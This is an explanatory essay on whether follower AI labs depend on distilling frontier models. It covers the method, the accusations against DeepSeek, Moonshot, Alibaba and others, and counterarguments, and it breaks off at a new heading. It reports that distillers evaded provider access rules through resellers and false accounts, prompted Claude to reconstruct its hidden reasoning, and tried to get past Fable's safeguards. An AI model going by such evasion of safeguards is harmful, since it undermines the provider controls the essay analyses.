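# Whether follower AI labs depend on distilling frontier models' outputs

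## What distillation is and what depending on it would mean

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers first used it to turn large, expensive models into small, cheap ones. Companies and governments now argue over it. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation. In November 2026 a US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In the same report, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), two people who know the Chinese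 developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Whether followers depend on distillation also matters to the debate over whether frontier labs, the developers with the most capable models at a given time, should pause. A common objection to a pause is that followers, whose best models trail, would use the time to catch up. But if followers advance by learning from the leaders' newest models, a pause would slow them too, because they would have nothing newer to learn from. The objection holds if followers would advance almost as fast by themselves.

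### From probabilities to text

The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then at Google. They wanted to compress a large network, or the average of many networks, into one small enough to serve to the public. An image classifier gives a probability to every label it knows, and they saw that the probabilities of the wrong labels contain information that a student network can't get from the correct label alone. For a picture of a BMW, a good network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot".

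Inside the network each label $i$ has a score $z_i$, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution and raises the tiny probabilities enough to influence training. To distil, the developer runs the teacher at a high temperature, records its probabilities $p_i$ for each training example, and adjusts the student, at the same temperature, to minimize the cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities $q_i$ equal the teacher's. After training, the student runs at $T = 1$.

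On a standard test of handwritten digit recognition, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained without the large network's help, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single parameter, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits had conveyed what a 3 looks like.

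A language model produces one such distribution for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose that for the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives "Canberra" 90 per cent, "Sydney" 7 per cent and everything else the remaining 3. A student trained on these probabilities can learn the right answer, the most likely wrong answer, and how much probability the teacher assigns to it. A customer who sends the prompt through a commercial interface gets back only the word "Canberra", and so has to set $p$ to 1 for "Canberra" and to 0 for everything else. The sum above then reduces to $-\log q_{\text{Canberra}}$. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and it would work the same way if a person had written the word. The customer could slowly estimate the 7 per cent by repeating the question, but each token in a long answer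 has a new context, and resampling all of them would exceed any realistic budget.

According to *SODA* (2026), a paper on newer distillation methods, models such as GPT-5 or Claude in practice provide only text, and the standard way to distill them is to fine-tune another model on that text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who uses such data in his work on the open model Olmo 3, therefore argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that what people now call distillation is better described as synthetic data.

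Text is not always the weaker signal, though. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used an open teacher, so that it could compare training on text alone with training on the teacher's probabilities. The student had 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). On four sets of contest mathematics, it averaged 15.6 per cent by itself, 17.3 after fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and 32.8 after training to match the teacher's probabilities. Another method, which used only text, turned a few of the teacher's answers into a marking scheme and graded the student's own attempts against it. This brought the student to 45.9, compared with 56.5 for the teacher. Results from one small student in one subject settle little, but a provider should not count on hiding its probabilities for protection.

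### Where another model's outputs enter a training run

Training a modern model takes several stages, and text from another model can be used in nearly all of them. The public record is unusually complete for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for every stage and named the outside models used in making it.

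Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 44 days of a 56-day schedule and used 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, scientific PDFs and code. Text copied from frontier models could hardly make up most of a corpus that size. Lambert's upper estimate for the two largest distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleged is 400 billion tokens, or about 7 per cent of Olmo 3's total.

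Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe the next stage, mid-training, as a bridge from pretraining to everything after it. Developers use a shorter run on selected data to improve mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents while preserving general ability. For Olmo 3, this run covered 100 billion tokens, about 57 billion of them from sources the team labelled synthetic. Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages into tidier text, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and two more OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, wrote reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that precedes an answer. In a trial run, one set of these traces added about 14 points on a mathematics test and 14 and 20 points on two coding tests. Lambert, in Interconnects, classes most distillation as data cleaning and considers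 it fairly harmless, since a developer uses many tokens to get a few good ones and several different models can do the job.

Supervised fine-tuning comes after mid-training and has a different purpose. In an exercise in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), readers train a small model first on knowledge questions and school mathematics, then on ordinary conversations, to keep reasoning separate from instruction following. Worked answers enter training most directly during supervised fine-tuning. Reuters found a small case from November 2024, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and further trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. The Olmo team used about 2.25 million prompts. Many of the reasoning traces came from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which both show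 their full reasoning, and GPT-4.1 wrote the tests used to filter out faulty programs.

Most closed providers hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so a distiller has to reconstruct it. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Distillers also target agent transcripts, which record a model using tools, browsing pages or editing code over many steps. Anthropic reported that Moonshot and MiniMax were targeting tool use and coding. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) presents a method for training small web-browsing agents in which a closed teacher model rewrites whole responses, reasoning and action together, and the student trains on the rewritten text.

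Many developers add a round of preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The Olmo team took the better answers from a large Qwen3 model and the worse ones from a tiny Qwen3 model. Ettinger and colleagues found that, by this stage, training Olmo 3 to imitate the large model's traces made it worse, but training it on the contrast between better and worse answers still improved it.

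Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts. A program checked mathematical answers against a reference and ran code against tests, and a language model graded open conversation on a scale from 0 to 1. The student has to generate the attempts itself, which Lambert notes takes most of the computing at this stage. But a teacher can still write new tasks, which Anthropic says distillers collected by the tens of thousands, and can provide the grades used as the reward. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as such a grader. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that those grades fed a live training run, because the requests were scattered across so many accounts, and guessed that they were for a small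 experiment.

### What does not count

A distiller trains on the teacher's outputs and never holds its weights, the file of parameters that is the model itself. Someone who steals that file has the whole model, including every probability it can produce. Someone who downloads weights that a developer has published and trains them further is building on open weights, usually with permission. A lab can also rebuild a rival's method without using its model, by reading its papers or hiring its staff. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, distinguishes this kind of copying from training on outputs in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, and Epoch AI treats this as a case of innovations spreading. Just learning that something works can prompt rivals to pursue it.

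One product can combine several routes. DeepSeek made a set of small reasoning models by training Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 weights on text from R1, so the base came from open weights and the reasoning from distillation. The distinctions matter because access to each route is controlled differently. A provider can block an account to stop it from collecting outputs, but it cannot recall a published paper or weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

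### Permission

Frontier labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic acknowledged in the same post where it accused rivals of distilling its models. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the small Qwen3 models beat Olmo 3 on knowledge tests because Alibaba distilled them from its largest model. Lambert believes that Claude Sonnet outperformed the larger Claude Opus for a time because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

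The dispute is over distilling another company's model. In its May 2025 agreement with business customers, OpenAI gives them ownership of outputs but forbids them to use those outputs to develop competing models. It makes exceptions for customised versions of OpenAI's own models and for models that only sort or classify data and that the customer keeps from third parties. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* place the same ban on consumers, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contain similar restrictions. Anthropic also offers no commercial access in China, so a developer there who uses its models breaks its access rules even without training on the outputs. "Unauthorised distillation" below means distillation that breaks a provider's terms or access rules.

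Distillation that breaks a contract does not necessarily break the law. Reuters says distillation is not illegal, although US officials warned Chinese regulators in July 2026 that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. Providers have done little to enforce their contract clauses against distillation. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that academics and open-model builders in the United States worried about these clauses in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry faded in 2024 without any provider having acted against a small developer.

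### Three ways to depend

A claim that followers "depend on" distillation can mean at least three things. It can be about the level of their current models, or how much weaker a follower's best model would be today if the follower had never trained on anyone else's outputs. It can be about speed, or how much more slowly the follower's models would improve from now on without new outputs to train on. Or it can be about the ceiling, the highest level the follower could ever reach without a stronger teacher.

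A lab can depend on another lab's model for its level, its speed or its ceiling, and it can easily depend on it in one of these ways without the others. Suppose a lab once collected a few hundred thousand reasoning traces and used them as cold-start data, the example solutions that let a model succeed in some of its first attempts at reinforcement learning. It has trained on its own model's attempts ever since. The teacher model contributed a good deal to the lab's present level, but if access ended tomorrow, next year's model might still arrive on time. Another lab uses a rival's model to clean data and write tests because its own chips are scarce. It depends on the rival for speed, since losing that help might turn six months' work into a year's, but it would still finish the work. A third lab could build today's model without any outside text but lack the computing power or the ideas to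 go beyond what the leaders have shown to be possible. It depends on them for its ceiling but not its level. A pure imitator depends in all three ways and would probably stall somewhere near its teacher's level, though Lambert's story of Sonnet and Opus is a reason not to treat that as a law.

Much of the public argument does not distinguish between these. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and favours export controls on chips, wrote that their advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. That is chiefly a claim about level. Lambert doubts that distillation makes a difference easily measured as a time gap between a Chinese model and its teacher, which is a claim about lag. According to AsiaOne, the Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers cautioned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for breakthroughs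 by stronger providers, which is a claim about speed and the ceiling. Because these claims concern different things, all three could be right.

Followers' present level matters least for a pause, because a pause doesn't affect the models they have already trained. It stops better models from arriving, but followers can keep distilling from existing ones if the leaders keep selling access. A follower far behind the frontier could do this for some time before the lack of better models affected it.

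## The view that distillation is the core of Chinese labs' progress

American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to the best chips, yet those developers keep releasing models that come close to American ones. People who hold this view think the developers make up for some of the computing power they lack by training on the outputs of American models, though another possible explanation is that chips matter less than Washington hoped. A frontier lab spends heavily to find out how to make a model finish a long piece of work or repair a large program. Once the lab sells access to the model, a customer can collect examples of it doing these tasks and train on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that the customer gets the skill for a fraction of the time, computing power and money that it took to develop. It adds that reasoning drives performance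 on nearly every task, so a developer who copies a model's reasoning also improves in areas it never asked the model about.

The rest of the case comes from how the accused companies behave. They keep coming back after Anthropic closes their accounts. Anthropic counted millions of exchanges (each a prompt and the model's reply) in its first disclosure in February 2026, and well over a hundred million that summer. The companies mostly ask for reasoning, coding and tool use, and at least one moved to a new American model within a day of its release. Proponents argue that a company that could do as well alone would not go to this trouble.

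Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, state this view most plainly. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The US official quoted by Reuters similarly said that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Anthropic's wording, "in significant part", is more cautious.

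### The first accusations

When DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said on Fox News that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. Neither published evidence that outsiders could check. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to free-ride on American labs' work in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026. It also said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions.

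Eleven days later, Anthropic gave figures for its own accusations: over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 13 million by MiniMax. In these cases and the later ones, the companies gained access through resellers and false accounts.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that the timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's public product plans. The underlying logs are not public, but a provider is well placed to identify its customers, so the identities are probably the most reliable part of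 the record.

All three companies wanted some mixture of reasoning, tool use and coding. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and also had it write politically acceptable versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to avoid such subjects. Moonshot's requests also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer, and the company later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax focused on agents that write code and on coordinating tools.

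DeepSeek, whose R1 had started the dispute, accounted for less than one per cent of the exchanges. That weakens the case that DeepSeek owes its success to distilling Claude. It is little evidence about DeepSeek's use of other companies' models, because Anthropic can see only its own traffic.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Accusers take this as evidence that MiniMax wanted whatever the new model did better, since the older one could already supply clean text of ordinary quality. They argue that the speed also suggests a standing operation that watches for American releases. And if the newest outputs are the valuable ones, MiniMax would lose something as soon as a frontier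 lab stopped releasing models.

The episode supports less than that, though. Switching models often means changing one name in a program, and ordinary software companies also do it in the first days after a release because the newer model is usually better at the same work. MiniMax left more than half its traffic where it was. It evidently preferred the best teacher model on the market, but the switch doesn't show how much worse its own model would have been with the previous teacher.

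The White House adopted the accusation on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, issued a memo about distillation efforts that, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Kratsios also warned that the practice can strip out a model's guardrails. According to Security Management, he planned mainly to share information with American companies about attempted distillation and to work with them on defences. Claw Times reports that two days later the State Department cabled its posts worldwide, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and telling staff to warn foreign governments.

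Kratsios's wording poses a problem for this view. If distilled models only appear to match American ones, perhaps because they do well on published tests but worse elsewhere, then distillation has produced less progress than the scores suggest. This makes it harder for critics of Chinese models to argue both that the models are inferior copies and that distillation has nearly closed the gap.

### Alibaba and Kimi K3

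Anthropic next accused a much larger company, Alibaba, in a letter it presented to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June, ahead of a hearing on AI. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, from almost 25,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI lab.

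Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, cite a Reuters account of the letter in which Anthropic also argued that distillation helps China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most advanced model at the time and was not available to the general public. Anthropic later wrote that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, and that Alibaba had drawn on Opus 4.6 and 4.7, two models Anthropic sold openly. Outputs from Opus could bring Alibaba closer to Opus's capabilities, but Alibaba would have had to close the remaining gap to Mythos Preview by other means. The letter's claim is therefore plausible only if it means that distillation gives China a head start.

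In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On 22 July Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, the most capable model Anthropic sells to the public, on a large scale. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible.

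Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, dismissed the accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable to train K3 in a reply on X, quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. He argued that because Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, the accusation absurdly implied that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in 15 days. But eWeek dates a restriction on Fable 5 to 12 June, which implies that people outside Anthropic were already using the model about a month before K3 launched. Moonshot also would not have needed to train all of K3 on Fable's outputs. Pretraining the far smaller Olmo 3 took about 44 days, so Moonshot had very probably begun pretraining K3 before it could have collected any outputs from Fable. It could still have used a month's outputs for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On these dates, Fable is very unlikely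 to be the source of K3's general knowledge, but it could have improved K3's coding or reasoning late in training.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. This charge fits the view that Moonshot breaks American rules wherever it can, but it competes with distillation as an explanation of K3, because any strength the model gained from those chips did not come from Claude.

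### The September advisory and Anthropic's second report

The agencies published their joint advisory, AA26-251A, on 8 September. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) had taken billions of tokens over millions of exchanges from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies also asserted that distilling on this scale makes developing models much faster and cheaper.

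Much of the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists the American models each company used and the skills it sought. For DeepSeek's R1 and V3, those skills include legal work, question answering, creative writing and the use of agents. The agencies say Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3, seeking skills that included software engineering and mathematics. Alibaba wanted to improve customer-service dialogue, image creation and coding. MiniMax took reasoning traces and coding data for its M2 model. StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agent skills of its Step 4, and Zhipu had taken billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 output by mid-2026. The agencies present these points as findings but do not explain alongside them how they reached each one.

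Anthropic's report followed on 10 September and covered seven labs. It added Xiaomi and SenseTime to the labs the agencies had named and left out StepFun. Anthropic again claimed high confidence in its attributions. The counts for five of the labs cover periods of very different lengths, so the table also gives a daily average.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Daily average | Use of Claude, by Anthropic's account |
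|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million | Reasoning traces, agent tasks, software engineering |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 | Reasoning traces, answers to Moonshot's own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 | Reasoning traces, answers to DeepSeek's own customers |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 | Reasoning traces, cleaning and grading of training data |
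| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 | Reworked customer conversations and coding sessions, grading |

In two weeks of July, DeepSeek sent Claude about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to its entire earlier campaign in February. Anthropic gave no counts for SenseTime or MiniMax. It says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, and it believes that MiniMax gathered such transcripts through its own resale business.

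The Alibaba case provides the most specific link between American models' outputs and finished Chinese models. Anthropic says that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning traces into examples for supervised fine-tuning and used them to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. At its peak, the campaign involved nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

The new total overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two should not be added together, but they can be roughly compared. Even if all 28.8 million of the earlier exchanges fell in May or the first days of June, at least 122 million remain for the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic after Anthropic publicly accused it, or Anthropic later traced to Alibaba a lot of traffic it had missed. Accusers would take such an increase as a sign of how badly Alibaba needs Claude. If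 Anthropic had missed traffic, the growth in the published numbers from February to September partly reflects better detection and can't be used as a measure of growth in distillation.

According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to get cybersecurity training data from Fable, the best Claude model, before releasing GLM 5.3, but gave up after Fable's safeguards thwarted the attempt. Its staff then switched to another American lab's leading model and used the older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. MiniMax, by contrast, had moved quickly to the newest Claude model.

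### Evidence from Chinese documents

The evidence so far comes from American companies and officials describing what they saw from outside. In a November 2026 article carried by AsiaOne, Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The reporters concluded that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. They found companies writing software to automate it and specialist workers preparing material for it. This evidence has an advantage over the outside accounts because Chinese researchers and companies wrote the documents themselves, mostly without the dispute in mind.

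In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o draw up plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such teams. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to Chinese teams short of computing power because an American model answers a hard question once and they can train on the answer repeatedly.

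The documents show that the practice is widespread, but they are weaker evidence about its role at the frontier. The published examples mostly concern small models for particular jobs, and by February 2026 GPT-4o was nearly two years old and well behind the best American models. A team that is satisfied with GPT-4o as a teacher does not depend on new releases from OpenAI. According to Reuters, government documents encourage distillation because it makes AI cheap enough to use throughout manufacturing, but they do not instruct companies to distil American models. A factory can follow the policy by compressing a large Chinese model into a small one.

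The US official's remark about the main reason for the narrower gap comes from the same article's account of the July talks with Chinese regulators. Reuters published no analysis showing how Washington had ranked distillation above the other causes.

### From queries to progress

Most of the numbers in this record are counts of queries to Claude. They don't measure how much the companies' models improved as a result, which is what this view is about. The agencies explicitly infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the critical core of these companies' model development.

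This argument has some merit, because companies seldom spend money and risk sanctions for data they don't use. But their spending shows only the minimum the data is worth to them, and that minimum may be low, since the agencies themselves report that the companies cut their costs by buying subscriptions in bulk. The sophistication of the companies' methods is even harder to interpret, because a company shut out of Claude needs ingenious workarounds to use it for anything, including the everyday programming for which other companies pay a monthly fee.

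Scale means little without a comparison. Billions of tokens is an enormous amount for a customer to order but a small fraction of the trillions used in pretraining, though it might be a large share of the data for supervised fine-tuning. Which comparison is right depends on how many tokens an exchange contains and where in training the company used them, and a count of exchanges doesn't establish either.

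How a developer uses the text also matters, sometimes more than the amount. In the contest-mathematics experiment described earlier, the small student gained far more from a marking scheme drawn from a few of the teacher's answers than from imitating the answers. If two companies had used those two methods, nobody could have told from their query counts which had gained more.

The counts also include work that is not distillation in the sense used here. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of them for training. Zhipu sent over 3 million exchanges in ten days, most of them to clean up material it had already collected, so a single reasoning trace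 may account for several exchanges. Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure and work on model architecture, and the agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software.

Passing off Claude's answers as Kimi's may reflect how Moonshot rated Kimi for those requests, but it doesn't improve Kimi unless Moonshot then trains on the answers. Using Claude for programming does speed up a lab's research, and it is a form of dependence on American AI, perhaps an important one. However, a lab could get much of the same help from a good open-weight model or a year-old Claude model.

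Other gaps in the record favour the accusers, because they mean the true volume of distillation across all American providers is almost certainly higher than the published totals, perhaps by a lot. Anthropic can count only the traffic on its own service that it manages to attribute, and transcripts that a lab buys from a reseller don't appear under the lab's name. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither September disclosure quantifies the part distillation plays in China's AI sector as a whole, and a higher total would not quantify it either.

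A comparison of two versions of the same model, one trained with the American outputs and one without, would show how much distillation contributed. Only the companies that make Qwen and Kimi could run it on those models. The closest evidence from an outsider comes from Anthropic, which reports that in its own research distillation gave "significant uplift" in agent work, coding and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected. This is the best direct support for the view because it concerns gains in a student model. But Anthropic published no figures with the claim and did not describe the student. That omission matters because a weak student has much more to learn from Claude than one that is already close to it, and the labs in question are among the strongest followers in the world. Anthropic also did not say how the student would have done with the same amount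 of text from an open model, which is the alternative available to a lab cut off from Claude.

Some details of the advisory also reduce confidence in it. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed in September. Both came out after the period the agencies give, and too late to have contributed to the original R1, which was released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant some of the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but then the list is little evidence about how DeepSeek trained the original R1, the model that made it famous. A smaller oddity is that Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gave away under a permissive licence, so Moonshot would have had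 no need to train on its outputs in secret.

The claim about Fable and K3, the best-known accusation of the year, is harder to explain because Anthropic's report does not support it. Anthropic says the campaigns it found targeted its Opus-class models, and its case study of Moonshot mentions Opus but never Fable. The full threat report, which also covers hacking and fraud, acknowledges only one case involving Fable or Mythos-class models. That was a distillation case, and the only attempt on Fable that the report describes is Zhipu's, which failed. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or has agreed not to publish.

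The evidence makes it very likely that several leading Chinese labs trained on large amounts of output from American models and valued it. The agencies' claim of shorter timelines is also plausible. Their word "core" implies that the labs would have made much less progress without this output, and the public evidence does not establish that. The official's "main reason" is a stronger claim still, because distillation would have to outweigh chips, engineering and published research, and nobody in Washington has publicly shown that comparison.

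### What the accusers stand to gain

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, often at higher prices, and wants the US government's help. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company appealed to the government while preparing to go public. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that Chinese open-weight models have undercut American ones on price for two years, and that an advisory attributing their low prices to theft affects the market whether or not its intelligence is sound.

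However, Anthropic's investors might not welcome the accusation. Osmonbekov asks in a headline how defensible a frontier lab's advantage is, and Anthropic's claim that rivals can copy its best skills cheaply suggests that the advantage is hard to defend. Anthropic has also admitted that its defences failed well over a hundred million times. These are reasons to think that Anthropic did not invent the campaigns. They are weaker evidence that it describes the effects accurately, because a large estimate helps to justify government protection.

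The dispute over chip exports gives the accusers another reason to favour a large estimate. Anthropic has long supported export controls, and each strong Chinese model looks like evidence that the controls have failed. In its February post, Anthropic argued that observers who can't see the distillation wrongly conclude that Chinese labs have innovated their way around the controls. It said the labs took capabilities from American models and needed advanced chips to do so at scale. On this account, Anthropic could cite weak Chinese models as a sign that the controls work and strong ones as a reason to reinforce them. The account may still be true, but Chinese success can't count as evidence for it.

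The US government had its own uses for the claim. Axios noted that the April memo came out as Trump prepared for a trip to Beijing to seek economic concessions. According to Claw Times, the State Department's cable was partly meant to lay the groundwork for later approaches to foreign governments. The opening question in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that US officials were threatening investigations and sanctions by the end of July. When Reuters published the official's remark in November, Washington had just announced tighter chip restrictions and Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping.

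The administration also wanted to act against Chinese companies without harming the open-weight models that many American businesses rely on. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes how Kratsios did this by praising legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation and condemning large-scale, covert distillation. This distinction, which rests on permission and secrecy, may be a sound basis for sanctions, but a student model learns the same amount from a given text whether or not its developer had permission to use it.

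## The view that distillation helps but could be replaced

How much a student model gains from a particular teacher's text depends on what else its developer could have used. Some people who train models professionally accept that Chinese labs distil American models and benefit from it, but think the labs had good alternatives. They expect that a lab that lost Claude and GPT tomorrow would get most of the same results in other ways, though it would need more time and money.

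Nathan Lambert has made this case at length. The interview *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs* introduces him as a post-training lead at Ai2, the institute behind Olmo 3, so he worked on the part of training where other models' outputs are most useful. In mid-2026 he wrote in his newsletter, *Interconnects*, that he had left Ai2 and that one of his goals was to create a "vibrant and diverse open (model) ecosystem". He also opposes new restrictions on distillation, which would probably hurt American open-model developers too. He therefore has reasons to prefer a low estimate of how much distillation helps, as Anthropic has reasons to prefer a high one.

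### Uneven benefits and borrowed computing power

Lambert published his main argument in Interconnects in February 2026, in response to Anthropic's first accusations. He called the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A lab that has never built the training for some skill can improve its model enormously with a quick batch of outputs from the best model, and catch up much sooner than it would have alone. But the skills worth copying keep changing. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was better than any other model at navigating long agent tasks, which made it valuable to distill. Lambert expected that advantage to shrink within months, as had already happened in mathematics, where developers now have plenty of models to distill. If he is right, a follower that lost access to Claude would lack the newest skill only until another model had it.

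He also thinks that using a teacher's outputs well is difficult enough to count as research. Researchers have often found that text from a particular teacher makes the student worse, for reasons they can't predict. In July, on *Open models recap*, a podcast with Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, Lambert said that the best public dataset for teaching reasoning by supervised fine-tuning still came from QwQ-32B, an old open model from Alibaba. He and many others had tried to improve on it with stronger teachers and failed. He wasn't even sure that full reasoning traces from Claude or Gemini would make Olmo smarter.

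This is some of the best support for the view, because it suggests that a lab can replace a frontier teacher with an older open one and lose little. But it comes from public research, mostly on small student models. Lambert offered a possible explanation that would limit how far the finding applies. The students' earlier training may have been so close to Qwen's that they could not adopt a different teacher's style without redoing that training. A large lab has the resources to redo it. Lambert suspects that the Chinese labs have worked out how to learn from models like Opus, and said he would love them to explain how.

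Lambert also points out that answers bought from Anthropic are computed on Anthropic's chips, so a Chinese lab with more money than it can spend on chips can buy answers instead. He thinks it is far easier to get into a forbidden service than to smuggle in tens of thousands of processors and set them up. Paying by use is also less risky than committing to a large cluster. Ai2 also relied on outside computing power. To make synthetic data for Olmo 3, it used millions of processor hours on Frontier, an American government supercomputer, along with cloud credits from a public research programme, because it could not have afforded the equivalent itself.

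Lambert concluded that distillation was not a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training results. But his point about computing power is in tension with that conclusion. If access to Claude is a way around a shortage of chips, a lab that loses access is short of chips again, and export controls make chips the hardest resource to replace. Generating the data with an open model instead would require processors, which a lab short of them would have to take from other work.

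### Starting reinforcement learning without a teacher

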